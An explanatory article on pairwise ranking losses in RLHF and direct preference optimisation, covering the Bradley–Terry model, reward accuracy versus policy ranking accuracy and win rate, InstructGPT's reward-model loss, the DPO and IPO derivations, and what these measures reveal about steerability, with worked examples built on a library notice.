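# Pairwise ranking losses in RLHF and direct preference optimisation, and their use as evaluation metrics for steerability

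## Preference pairs, ranking accuracy and steerability

Pairwise ranking losses train language models using comparisons between answers. Someone reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and training then adjusts a model to score that answer higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), two widely used ways of turning a raw language model into an assistant, both use such losses. Researchers also use the comparisons to evaluate models, by measuring the share of pairs that a model orders correctly. It is less clear whether this measure can show that a model does what different users ask of it.

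Suppose a librarian asks a chat assistant, "Make this notice more formal: the library's shut Monday because the heating broke, come back Tuesday." This text is the *prompt*, and whatever the model writes back is a *response*. The model writes two responses. Response A is "The library will close on Monday owing to a fault in the heating system and will reopen on Tuesday." Response B is "The library is shut on Monday as the heating has broken, so please come on Tuesday." An annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the *chosen* response A and the *rejected* response B together form a *preference pair*. The pair does not record how much better A is, or whether either response is good.

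A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Because these products are tiny, researchers use their logarithms, called *log-probabilities*. For example, forty tokens with a probability of one half each have a combined probability of about one in a trillion, but a log-probability of about −27.7. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response, and long responses tend to have low values simply because they contain more tokens.

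### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. First, hired labellers wrote demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a *reward model* to predict which response a labeller would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as a score. Finally, the fine-tuned model, or policy, generated responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updated the policy to produce higher-scoring responses.

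In that last step, a policy that maximises the reward model's score without limit can drift into text on which the score means little. The team therefore kept a frozen copy of the model from the first step, the *reference model*, and subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's log-probabilities rise above the reference model's. The penalty's weight is β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which merges the second and third steps by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

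### The Bradley–Terry model

Both methods need a rule that connects scores to choices. People disagree, and one person may choose differently on different days, so the rule has to yield a probability that someone prefers A to B. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each response a reward r and sets

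P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at 2, about 0.98 at 4, and about 0.12 at −2. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the *margin*. If the two notices have rewards of 3 and 1, the margin is 2 and the model predicts that A will be chosen about 88% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 101 give the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula.

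The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preference margins add, as well as that preferences follow a consistent order. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the example that if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. The first two probabilities correspond to margins of 0.405 and 0.847, which sum to 1.252, and σ(1.252) is 0.778. Real annotators' preferences need not follow this rule, and those of a group whose members want different things may well break it.

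### Losses and metrics

The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the annotator's choice. It falls as the margin in favour of the chosen response grows. A *loss* used for training has to vary smoothly so that an optimiser can work out which small change to each of the model's parameters would lower it. A *metric* doesn't need to vary smoothly, because it is only used to judge the result.

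The number of correctly ordered pairs works as a metric but not as a training loss. Margins of 0.1 and 5 both count as correct, and a small change to either leaves the count unchanged, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. The pairwise loss is 0.64 for the first margin and 0.007 for the second, and minimising it continues to widen the margin after the pair is correctly ordered.

In practice, a model's loss can also worsen while other metrics improve. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, the loss on held-out data began to worsen after one pass through the training set. They trained for sixteen passes anyway, because further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the responses.

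### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Papers on preference training report three metrics under names such as "accuracy" and "preference rate". Two are computed on text already in a dataset, and the third is computed on text that the trained model generates for the evaluation.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Who produced the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | The reward model, or DPO's implicit reward, scores the chosen response above the rejected one | Whoever or whatever wrote the pairs in the dataset |
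| Policy ranking accuracy | The policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one | Whoever or whatever wrote the pairs in the dataset |
| Win rate | A judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's | The trained model itself, and the opponent |

In RLHF, *reward accuracy* measures the reward model, which is a separate network from the one users talk to. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the left-out group. Both figures are better than they look, because the labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

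DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy defines an implicit reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the reference model's. Reward accuracy under DPO therefore depends on how much training has changed each response's probability, whereas *policy ranking accuracy* depends on the probabilities after training. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) stress this difference in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. In an invented example using the library notice, the reference model gives the formal notice A a log-probability of −40 and the casual notice B one of −34. After DPO training, the policy gives them −37 and −35. A has gained 3 and B has lost 1, so the implicit reward ranks A higher and the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy. But B is still e², or about 7.4, times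 as likely as A under the policy, so the same pair counts as a failure for policy ranking accuracy.

Chen and colleagues consider policy ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because people sample text from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. However, they do not recommend it as a measure of quality, because a network could classify other people's responses very well and still generate poor ones.

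*Win rate* avoids that objection because it tests responses the model writes. Zhang and Ranganath define it as the average probability, over sampled prompts and responses, that a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's response to the same prompt. They prove that win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the judge's probabilities, is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences in comparison data and how often the model produces each response. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition, because the model might almost never write either response in a pair it ranks correctly. The proof covers only evaluations based on comparison data alone, so it does not apply to tests that use other information, such as a measured reading level.

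A win rate is meaningful only with respect to a particular opponent and judge. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. The judge can matter as much. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO-trained model with summaries from a PPO-trained one. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% of the time when also asked to consider conciseness. Human judges chose them 58% of the time.

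### What steerability adds

In the library example, suppose a second member of staff, who runs the children's reading group, wants the same notice made chattier, with shorter words. For her, response A changes the notice in the wrong direction. A model that always produced something like A would satisfy only the first user, however well it wrote. Such a model lacks *steerability*, which is how reliably a model produces what a user asks for across many different requests.

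The meaning of "steerability" has shifted somewhat. Rafailov and colleagues use it to mean precise control over a language model's behaviour, and they present training on human preferences as the existing way to get it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, define it as how well someone with a specific goal can guide a model to that goal, which they distinguish from what the model can produce at all. To measure steerability separately, they sampled an image from an image generator, showed it to a person, and gave that person five attempts to make the same generator reproduce it. The generator was therefore able to produce the target, but separate annotators rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time.

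Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, emphasise the variety of goals in a benchmark. They observe that benchmarks built from chat logs are skewed towards common requests. Many people ask for text that is "more formal and longer", but few ask for text that is more formal and shorter, so a model that does well on the first kind of request can fail the second with little effect on its average score. Their test samples goals evenly and measures the distance between the requested and produced attributes of a text, such as length and reading difficulty.

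Chang and colleagues argue for that distance by comparing it with older ways of scoring a model, including ranking accuracy. They write that losses based on ranking accuracy "emphasize relative rather than absolute response quality", and cite the InstructGPT and DPO papers as examples. This remark does not clearly distinguish a loss from a metric. Both papers propose a pairwise loss for training, but neither relies on it to evaluate the finished model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used labellers' preferences as their main metric and added quality ratings from 1 to 7. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used win rates and, on a task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, the average reward at a given distance from the reference model. In their comparison, Chang and colleagues give ranking a score of one if the first output has the higher reward and zero otherwise, which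 is closer to reward accuracy than to either paper's loss.

The remark seems accurate as a description of what a preference pair contains. The librarian's annotator would have marked A over B whether A was exactly as formal as she wanted or absurdly stiff. But a relative comparison can still take a user's goal into account. Vafa and colleagues themselves asked raters whether a person's fifth attempt was closer to the target image than the first, and the raters said yes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This pairwise score measures something about steering because the raters had the target in front of them. The question is then whether ranking losses are unsuitable as measures of steerability because they are relative, or whether the problem is which texts are compared and whose request they are judged against.

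## The reward-model loss in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), whom Chang and colleagues cite for this loss, took it from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. The InstructGPT team kept the form of the loss and changed how labellers produce the pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward models that learn from paired preferences, so its properties matter well beyond InstructGPT.

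### From a ranking to a loss

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Suppose the model writes two more versions of the library notice, C and D, and the labeller ranks the four A, C, B, D from best to worst. This ranking gives the preference pairs A over C, A over B, A over D, C over B, C over D and B over D.

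Ouyang and colleagues first pooled the pairs from all prompts, shuffled them and treated each as a separate training example, but the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They attribute this to repetition. Each of the K responses to a prompt appears in K−1 pairs (eight when K is nine), and each pair could contribute to a separate update, so one pass over the pairs amounts to several passes over the texts. The team therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into the same update. This stopped the overfitting and considerably improved both accuracy and loss on held-out data.

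Grouping the pairs also saves computation, because the network scores each response only once and nine scores are enough to work out all 36 margins. Ouyang and colleagues give only this reason in the main text of the conference version, which makes the grouping look like a mere convenience. Even with grouping, they trained for only one pass over the rankings, because further passes quickly raised the loss on held-out data.

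The paper's formula for the loss is

loss(θ) = −(1 / (K(K−1)/2)) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ].

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, and r_θ the score from a reward model with parameters θ. The logarithm is natural, and E is an average over the dataset. Read literally, the formula divides by the number of pairs twice, because an average over pairs already does so once. It makes more sense to add up the log terms for all of a prompt's pairs, divide by the number of pairs, and then average over prompts. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) wrote out such a sum, with the same divisor, in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They also tried a loss that trains the reward model to reproduce people's numerical ratings directly, so losses on absolute scores predate InstructGPT.

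The divisor stops long rankings from dominating. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it yields six times as many pairs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) deals with the overlap differently. It turns scientists' ratings of five AI-generated hypotheses into pairs and leaves out some of the possible pairs, also to prevent overfitting.

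Splitting a ranking into pairs also reduces statistical precision. The loss treats a labeller's ranking of nine notices as 36 separate choices, although it is one connected judgement. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this approach with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the true reward is a linear function of known features, as the paper assumes, both methods converge on it as the data grow, but the pairwise version has larger variance and so needs more rankings to reach the same precision.

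### How hard each pair pushes

For a single pair with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m), which equals log(1 + e^(−m)). The table lists the loss for several margins and the corresponding probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice.

| Margin | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
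| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The gradient weight is σ(−m), the rate at which the loss falls as the margin m grows. Each training update raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the weight determines how strongly the pair affects the update. A pair with a margin of −2 has about seven times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, and about 49 times the weight of one with a margin of 4. The updates therefore come mostly from pairs that the reward model still ranks incorrectly.

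The weight also never exceeds one. A pair ranked in the wrong order by a margin of 10 has a loss of about 10 but pushes the model only slightly harder than a pair in the wrong order by 4. This limits the damage from labellers' mistakes but does not remove it. If the labeller clicked on the wrong notice, a reward model that correctly favours the other one gives the pair a negative margin, and the pair pushes the model hard in the wrong direction.

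In the ranking of four notices, suppose the reward model gives A, C, B and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and −1. The six margins are 1, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 2, and the mean loss for the prompt is 0.158. The order is already correct, but every pair still pushes its two scores slightly further apart. C's score is 1 below A's and 1 above B's, so the pair with A pushes it down exactly as hard as the pair with B pushes it up. When both pairs are in the same update, these effects cancel, leaving only a small upward push from the pair with D.

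### Why a lower loss can mean a worse ranking

A pair's loss is log 2, or about 0.693, when its margin is zero, and it is below this value exactly when the reward model ranks the pair correctly. Each misranked pair therefore adds at least log 2 to the total loss, so the share of misranked pairs is at most the mean loss divided by log 2. A mean loss of 0.1 guarantees that at most about 14.4% of the pairs are misranked, but at a mean loss of 0.7 the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

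The bound works in one direction only, and it is often loose. For example, two reward models might each be tested on ten pairs. The first ranks nine pairs correctly and one incorrectly, each with a reward margin of 0.1. Its accuracy is 90%, but its mean loss is 0.654, barely better than that of a model that gives every response the same score. The second ranks eight pairs correctly with a margin of 3 and two incorrectly with a margin of 0.5. Its accuracy is 80% and its mean loss is 0.234, so choosing by loss would favour the second model even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

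The discrepancy arises because the loss depends on the size of the margins as well as their sign. Multiplying all of the first model's scores by 30 would leave every ranking unchanged but reduce the mean loss from 0.654 to 0.349. Multiplying the original scores by 100 would raise the loss to 1.000, because the one wrong pair would then have a margin of −10. The lowest mean loss that rescaling can achieve here is 0.325, at a margin of log 9 (about 2.2), where the model assigns a probability of 90% to its preferred response and is right 90% of the time. The loss therefore also depends on how well calibrated the model's confidence is, which accuracy does not measure.

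Trained reward models can also have a larger average margin without being more accurate. For *MathTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that act as maths tutors, researchers trained small reward models to compare teachers' responses. In one run they changed the loss so that the chosen response had to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed amount. The average margin rose from 2.60 to 7.68, but accuracy went from 0.80 to 0.79. Another model, trained on 22,000 examples, had an average margin of 3.26 and an accuracy of 0.60, while one trained on 3,600 examples from a different source had a margin of 1.57 and an accuracy of 0.77.

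An average accuracy can hide a bias in one direction. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited version. Their larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. That reward model would poorly serve a user who wants concise text.

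### The score's missing zero point

The loss depends only on margins, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change it, and the constant can differ between prompts. For example, one could add 100 to every score for the librarian's request and subtract 7 from every score for the next one. If the reward model gives notice A a score of 2 and a poem written for another prompt a score of 5, the loss therefore provides no basis for concluding that the poem is the better response to its prompt. The network shares its parameters across prompts, so its scores may be roughly comparable in practice, but training on pairs does not enforce this.

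Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by one constant so that the labellers' own demonstrations had a mean score of zero. Stiennon and colleagues had done the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset. After the shift, a positive score only loosely suggests that a response is better than a typical human demonstration, because a single constant fixes the average over all prompts but doesn't remove the differences in offset between prompts that training produced.

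The leftover offsets do not change which policy is best in the reinforcement-learning step. For each prompt, that step looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. Adding an offset c(x) to every response to prompt x changes the expected reward to

E[ r(x, y) + c(x) ] = E[ r(x, y) ] + c(x), with y drawn from π.

Every response to a prompt earns the same offset, so the offset raises the average reward of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The penalty does not depend on the reward, and neither does the term that Ouyang and colleagues added for their final models, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions that differ only by an offset for each prompt have the same optimal policy.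 They describe normalisation as a way to reduce the variance of the reward, which helps with training.

The scale of the scores, by contrast, affects the best policy. Doubling every score while leaving β unchanged has the same effect as halving β, because the reward then counts twice as much against the penalty. Two reward models can therefore lead to different policies even if they order every possible pair the same way and so have identical reward accuracy.

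A reward score is safe to use for comparing models that answer the same prompts, because each prompt's free offset appears in both averages and cancels in the difference. Ouyang and colleagues relied on such comparisons several times. They used the reward model's score on a validation set to choose among versions of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and to pick the worked examples for GPT-3's prompt after two authors had each spent an hour looking for the best ones. People then judged the results.

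### Ties and disagreement

The InstructGPT interface encouraged labellers to mark a tie when two responses seemed about equally good, but the team dropped tied pairs before training the reward model. If the labeller had ranked C and B equal, the library prompt would have produced five pairs instead of six, and the training data would have contained no record of the tie.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method Nakano and colleagues used to keep tied pairs, which counts each tie as half a win for each response. The loss for a tie is then the average of the losses for margins m and −m, where m is the difference between the two responses' scores. This average is lowest when the scores are equal, where it is log 2 (about 0.693), and rises to 1.127 when they differ by 2. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together. Because even a perfectly learned tie has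 a loss of 0.693, mean losses from datasets with and without ties are not comparable.

Disagreement between labellers sets a similar lower bound on the loss. Suppose three out of four labellers would choose A over B. The expected loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. The expected loss there is 0.562, and no reward model can do better on that pair with new labellers. In the InstructGPT data, though, only one labeller judged most comparisons, because of cost. With only one label for a pair, the reward model could distinguish a 75% preference from a unanimous one only by generalising from similar pairs. A later section covers how much information about preference strength is lost this way.

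The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points, which is the rate given earlier as about 73%. The team hired a second group without a screening test and did not train on its judgements. This group agreed 77.3% of the time. In the earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, so the low figures are not simply due to careless contractors.

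These rates give context for the reward accuracies reported earlier, 72.4% for the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out. An appendix swaps the two labels, apparently by mistake. The paper uses "held-out" both for the labellers left out of training in that experiment and for the second group, whose agreement rate was 77.3%. The left-out labellers came from the original team, so the 69.6% accuracy was not measured on the second group.

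A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two labellers agree, because the model only has to predict the more popular choice, whereas two labellers agree only if both choose the same response. If 84% of labellers favoured the same response in every pair, two of them would agree about 73% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would equal the agreement rate. Assuming that the labellers are interchangeable, an agreement rate of 72.6% therefore puts the best possible accuracy somewhere between 73% and 84%. The 2022 reward models, with an accuracy of 72.4%, could have been anywhere from very close to this limit to more than ten points below it.

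For steerability, why labellers disagree matters more than how much. Averaging their choices is harmless if they disagree because some of them were careless, but if they want different things, a reward model with a single score per response can only learn a compromise. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest models that take a particular group's preferences as an input. They also note that their labellers had to guess what the customer behind each prompt wanted.

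### How the team judged the finished model

Ouyang and colleagues judged InstructGPT by people's preferences and ratings, and did not try to make the pairwise loss as low as possible. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have reached a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable and using it would have required far more computation, so they used one with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size. Whether a reward model that scores better on held-out pairs produces a better policy is a separate empirical question. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with similar scores on data like their training data can give very different rewards during policy training.

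The team took prompts for the preference comparisons and ratings from customers whose data it had not used in training. It compared each model's outputs with those of a fixed baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations, which it chose because that model performed near the middle of the range.

The team told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because it considered these more important in the end. A reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly could therefore still have ranked responses differently from the evaluators.

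Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Of everything the team measured, this comes closest to steerability, because labellers checked a response against a request and needed no second response for comparison. InstructGPT models met such constraints more often than GPT-3 did. But Ouyang and colleagues noticed, from using the largest model themselves, that it did worse when an instruction contained several constraints or asked for a summary with a specified number of sentences.

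## Direct preference optimisation and the rankings it leaves wrong

DPO applies the pairwise loss to the policy itself. Rafailov and colleagues used the closed-form solution to RLHF's reinforcement-learning step to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The margin in the loss measures how far training has moved the two responses' probabilities relative to each other, so a policy can reach a low loss on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability.

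### Deriving the loss

The reinforcement-learning step looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

Here π_ref is the reference model and KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away. For a given reward r, the best policy is

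π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective for each prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

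Suppose the only possible responses to the library prompt were the notices A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 under the reference model and rewards of 1, 0 and 0. At β = 0.5, A's factor is e², or about 7.4, and the best policy gives the three notices probabilities of 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. B and C have equal rewards, so they keep their original ratio of five to three. At β = 0.1, A's factor is e¹⁰ and its probability exceeds 0.999.

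With real text, nobody can compute Z(x). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸⁸ different responses of forty tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the difference into the pairwise loss, with the policy under training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

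L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

The expression inside σ is the margin between the two implicit rewards. Computing it requires only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses, so the policy does not need to generate text during training.

The cancellation also sets the zero point that reward models lack, as described earlier. Rewards that differ only by an offset for each prompt are equivalent, and DPO's implicit reward is one specific member of such a family because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every such family has a member of this form, so the change of variables can still represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model could describe.

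Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The update is weighted by σ(−m), as in a reward model, and multiplied by β, but m is now the margin between implicit rewards. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the σ(−m) weighting, the language model could degenerate.

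### How Rafailov and colleagues tested it

In the first test, the team trained a version of GPT-2 to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. Since a policy can gain reward by drifting from the reference model, the team measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model after every 100 training steps, across 22 runs with different methods and settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. PPO did worse even when it received the classifier's true reward instead of a learned one, although both methods optimise the same objective.

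Rafailov and colleagues had no true reward for summaries and dialogue, so they used win rates judged by GPT-4. Against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, the DPO model won about 61% of comparisons and the PPO model 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. For dialogue, they compared each method's responses with the preferred responses in the test set, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on them. The comparison with PPO is weaker here because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned base model. They instead compared DPO with picking the best of 128 samples according to a reward model, which performed about as well.

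These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters. They support the claim that DPO produces good text while departing only modestly from the reference model, which is what its objective rewards.

### A finite target for the margin

The pairwise loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a pair with a single label has no margin at which training should stop. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty for leaving the reference model can then fail to restrain the policy. If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model fits only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy gives y′ a probability of zero, however large the penalty's weight β.

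Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. Suppose 80% of people would choose notice A over notice B. If only one annotator compares them and picks A, the dataset records a unanimous choice, and perfect training would drive B's probability to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because practitioners regularise its reward model, which therefore underfits and never reaches the infinite rewards that the data imply. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

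Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured in *nats*, the units of natural logarithms. IPO minimises

( h − 1/(2β) )².

The paper uses τ for β. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. A pair that has moved 9 nats has the same loss as one that has moved 1 nat, and the next update moves the 9-nat pair back towards the target. A larger β lowers the target, so the penalty still has an effect when every recorded preference is unanimous.

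In one example, a reference model gives each of two responses a probability of one half, and the first is always preferred. The optimal DPO policy always writes the first response, while the optimal IPO policy writes it with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. The team also trained small policies over three options, using one comparison for each pair. When the comparisons formed a consistent order, DPO converged on the top option for every value of β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty for departing from it was strong. These toy problems show how the two losses differ at their optimum, which a language model may not reach in training. The paper leaves tests on language models to future work.

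### What perfect training would produce

Chen and colleagues asked in 2024 what ranking a policy would have if DPO or RLHF succeeded completely. Let α be the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the training data contain the true shares, the ideal policy satisfies

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = ( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β).

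When β is small, the exponent 1/β turns a small majority among raters into a much larger one in the policy's outputs. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the formal notice A to B, the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and β is 0.1. The ratio 0.6/0.4 is 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the ideal policy writes A about 58 times for each time it writes B. Although 40% of raters preferred B, the policy would write it in fewer than 2% of the cases where it writes one of these two notices. At β = 1 the ratio would be 1.5 to 1, the same as among the raters.

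The table gives the ideal odds at β = 0.1 for other majorities, again with a reference model that gives both responses equal probability. The IPO columns use h = (2α − 1)/(2β), the value that minimises IPO's squared error averaged over raters who disagree.

| Raters preferring A | DPO or RLHF: shift in nats | Odds of A over B | IPO: shift in nats | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 7 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
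| 60% | 4.1 | 58 to 1 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 70% | 8.5 | about 4,800 to 1 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | about a million to 1 | 3 | 20 to 1 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5 | 148 to 1 |

The size of the shift also determines which of the reference model's rankings perfect training would correct. When 60% of raters prefer one response, DPO's optimum shifts the log-probability ratio towards it by 4.05 nats. If the reference model ranks the other response higher by more than that, the optimal policy still ranks it higher. In the earlier library example, the reference model ranked B above A by 6 nats, so with a 60% majority for A, B would still be about seven times as likely as A under the optimal policy. The majority would have to exceed about 65% to reverse the order.

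IPO has a similar limit. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. At β = 0.1, this applies to every gap above 5 nats. IPO's finite target, which protects the policy from overfitting, also prevents it from correcting these gaps.

The objective balances the raters' preferences against closeness to the reference model, so the policy can rank some rejected responses above the preferred ones even when training works as intended. Whether such a pair counts as an error depends on whether the policy was meant to rank it correctly.

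### How low the loss must fall

An actual policy stops somewhere short of the optimum, so Chen and colleagues also worked out what its loss says about its ranking. Let c be the reference model's gap in nats, positive when it favours the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

The proof follows from the DPO loss. The implicit margin is β times how far, in nats, training has moved the pair's log-probability ratio toward the preferred response, and the policy ranks the pair correctly once this distance reaches c.

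| Reference gap c, in nats | Loss needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| −10 (already correct) | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 6 | 0.437 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 0.0067 |

A gap of 50 nats is plausible for long responses, whose log-probabilities run into the hundreds. Suppose training reduces the loss on such a pair to 0.1. The implicit margin is then 2.25, and dividing by β = 0.1 shows that the policy has moved 22.5 nats towards the preferred response. The implicit reward now orders the pair correctly and assigns a probability of about 90% to the annotator's choice. But the reference model favoured the rejected response by 50 nats, so the policy still favours it by about 27.5 nats, or a factor of nearly a trillion.

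This pair also now has little influence on training. Its gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.095, because the weight depends on the implicit margin and not on the policy's own ranking. A pair that the reference model already ranked correctly would have the same weight if its margin had grown by the same amount. The loss therefore does not prioritise pairs that are still in the wrong order.

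For the library notices, the reference gap is 6 nats, so at β = 0.1 the loss has to fall below 0.437 before the policy ranks the pair correctly. In the earlier example, training moved the pair by 4 nats, which gives a loss of 0.513, so the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Nobody could tell this from the loss without knowing the reference gap.

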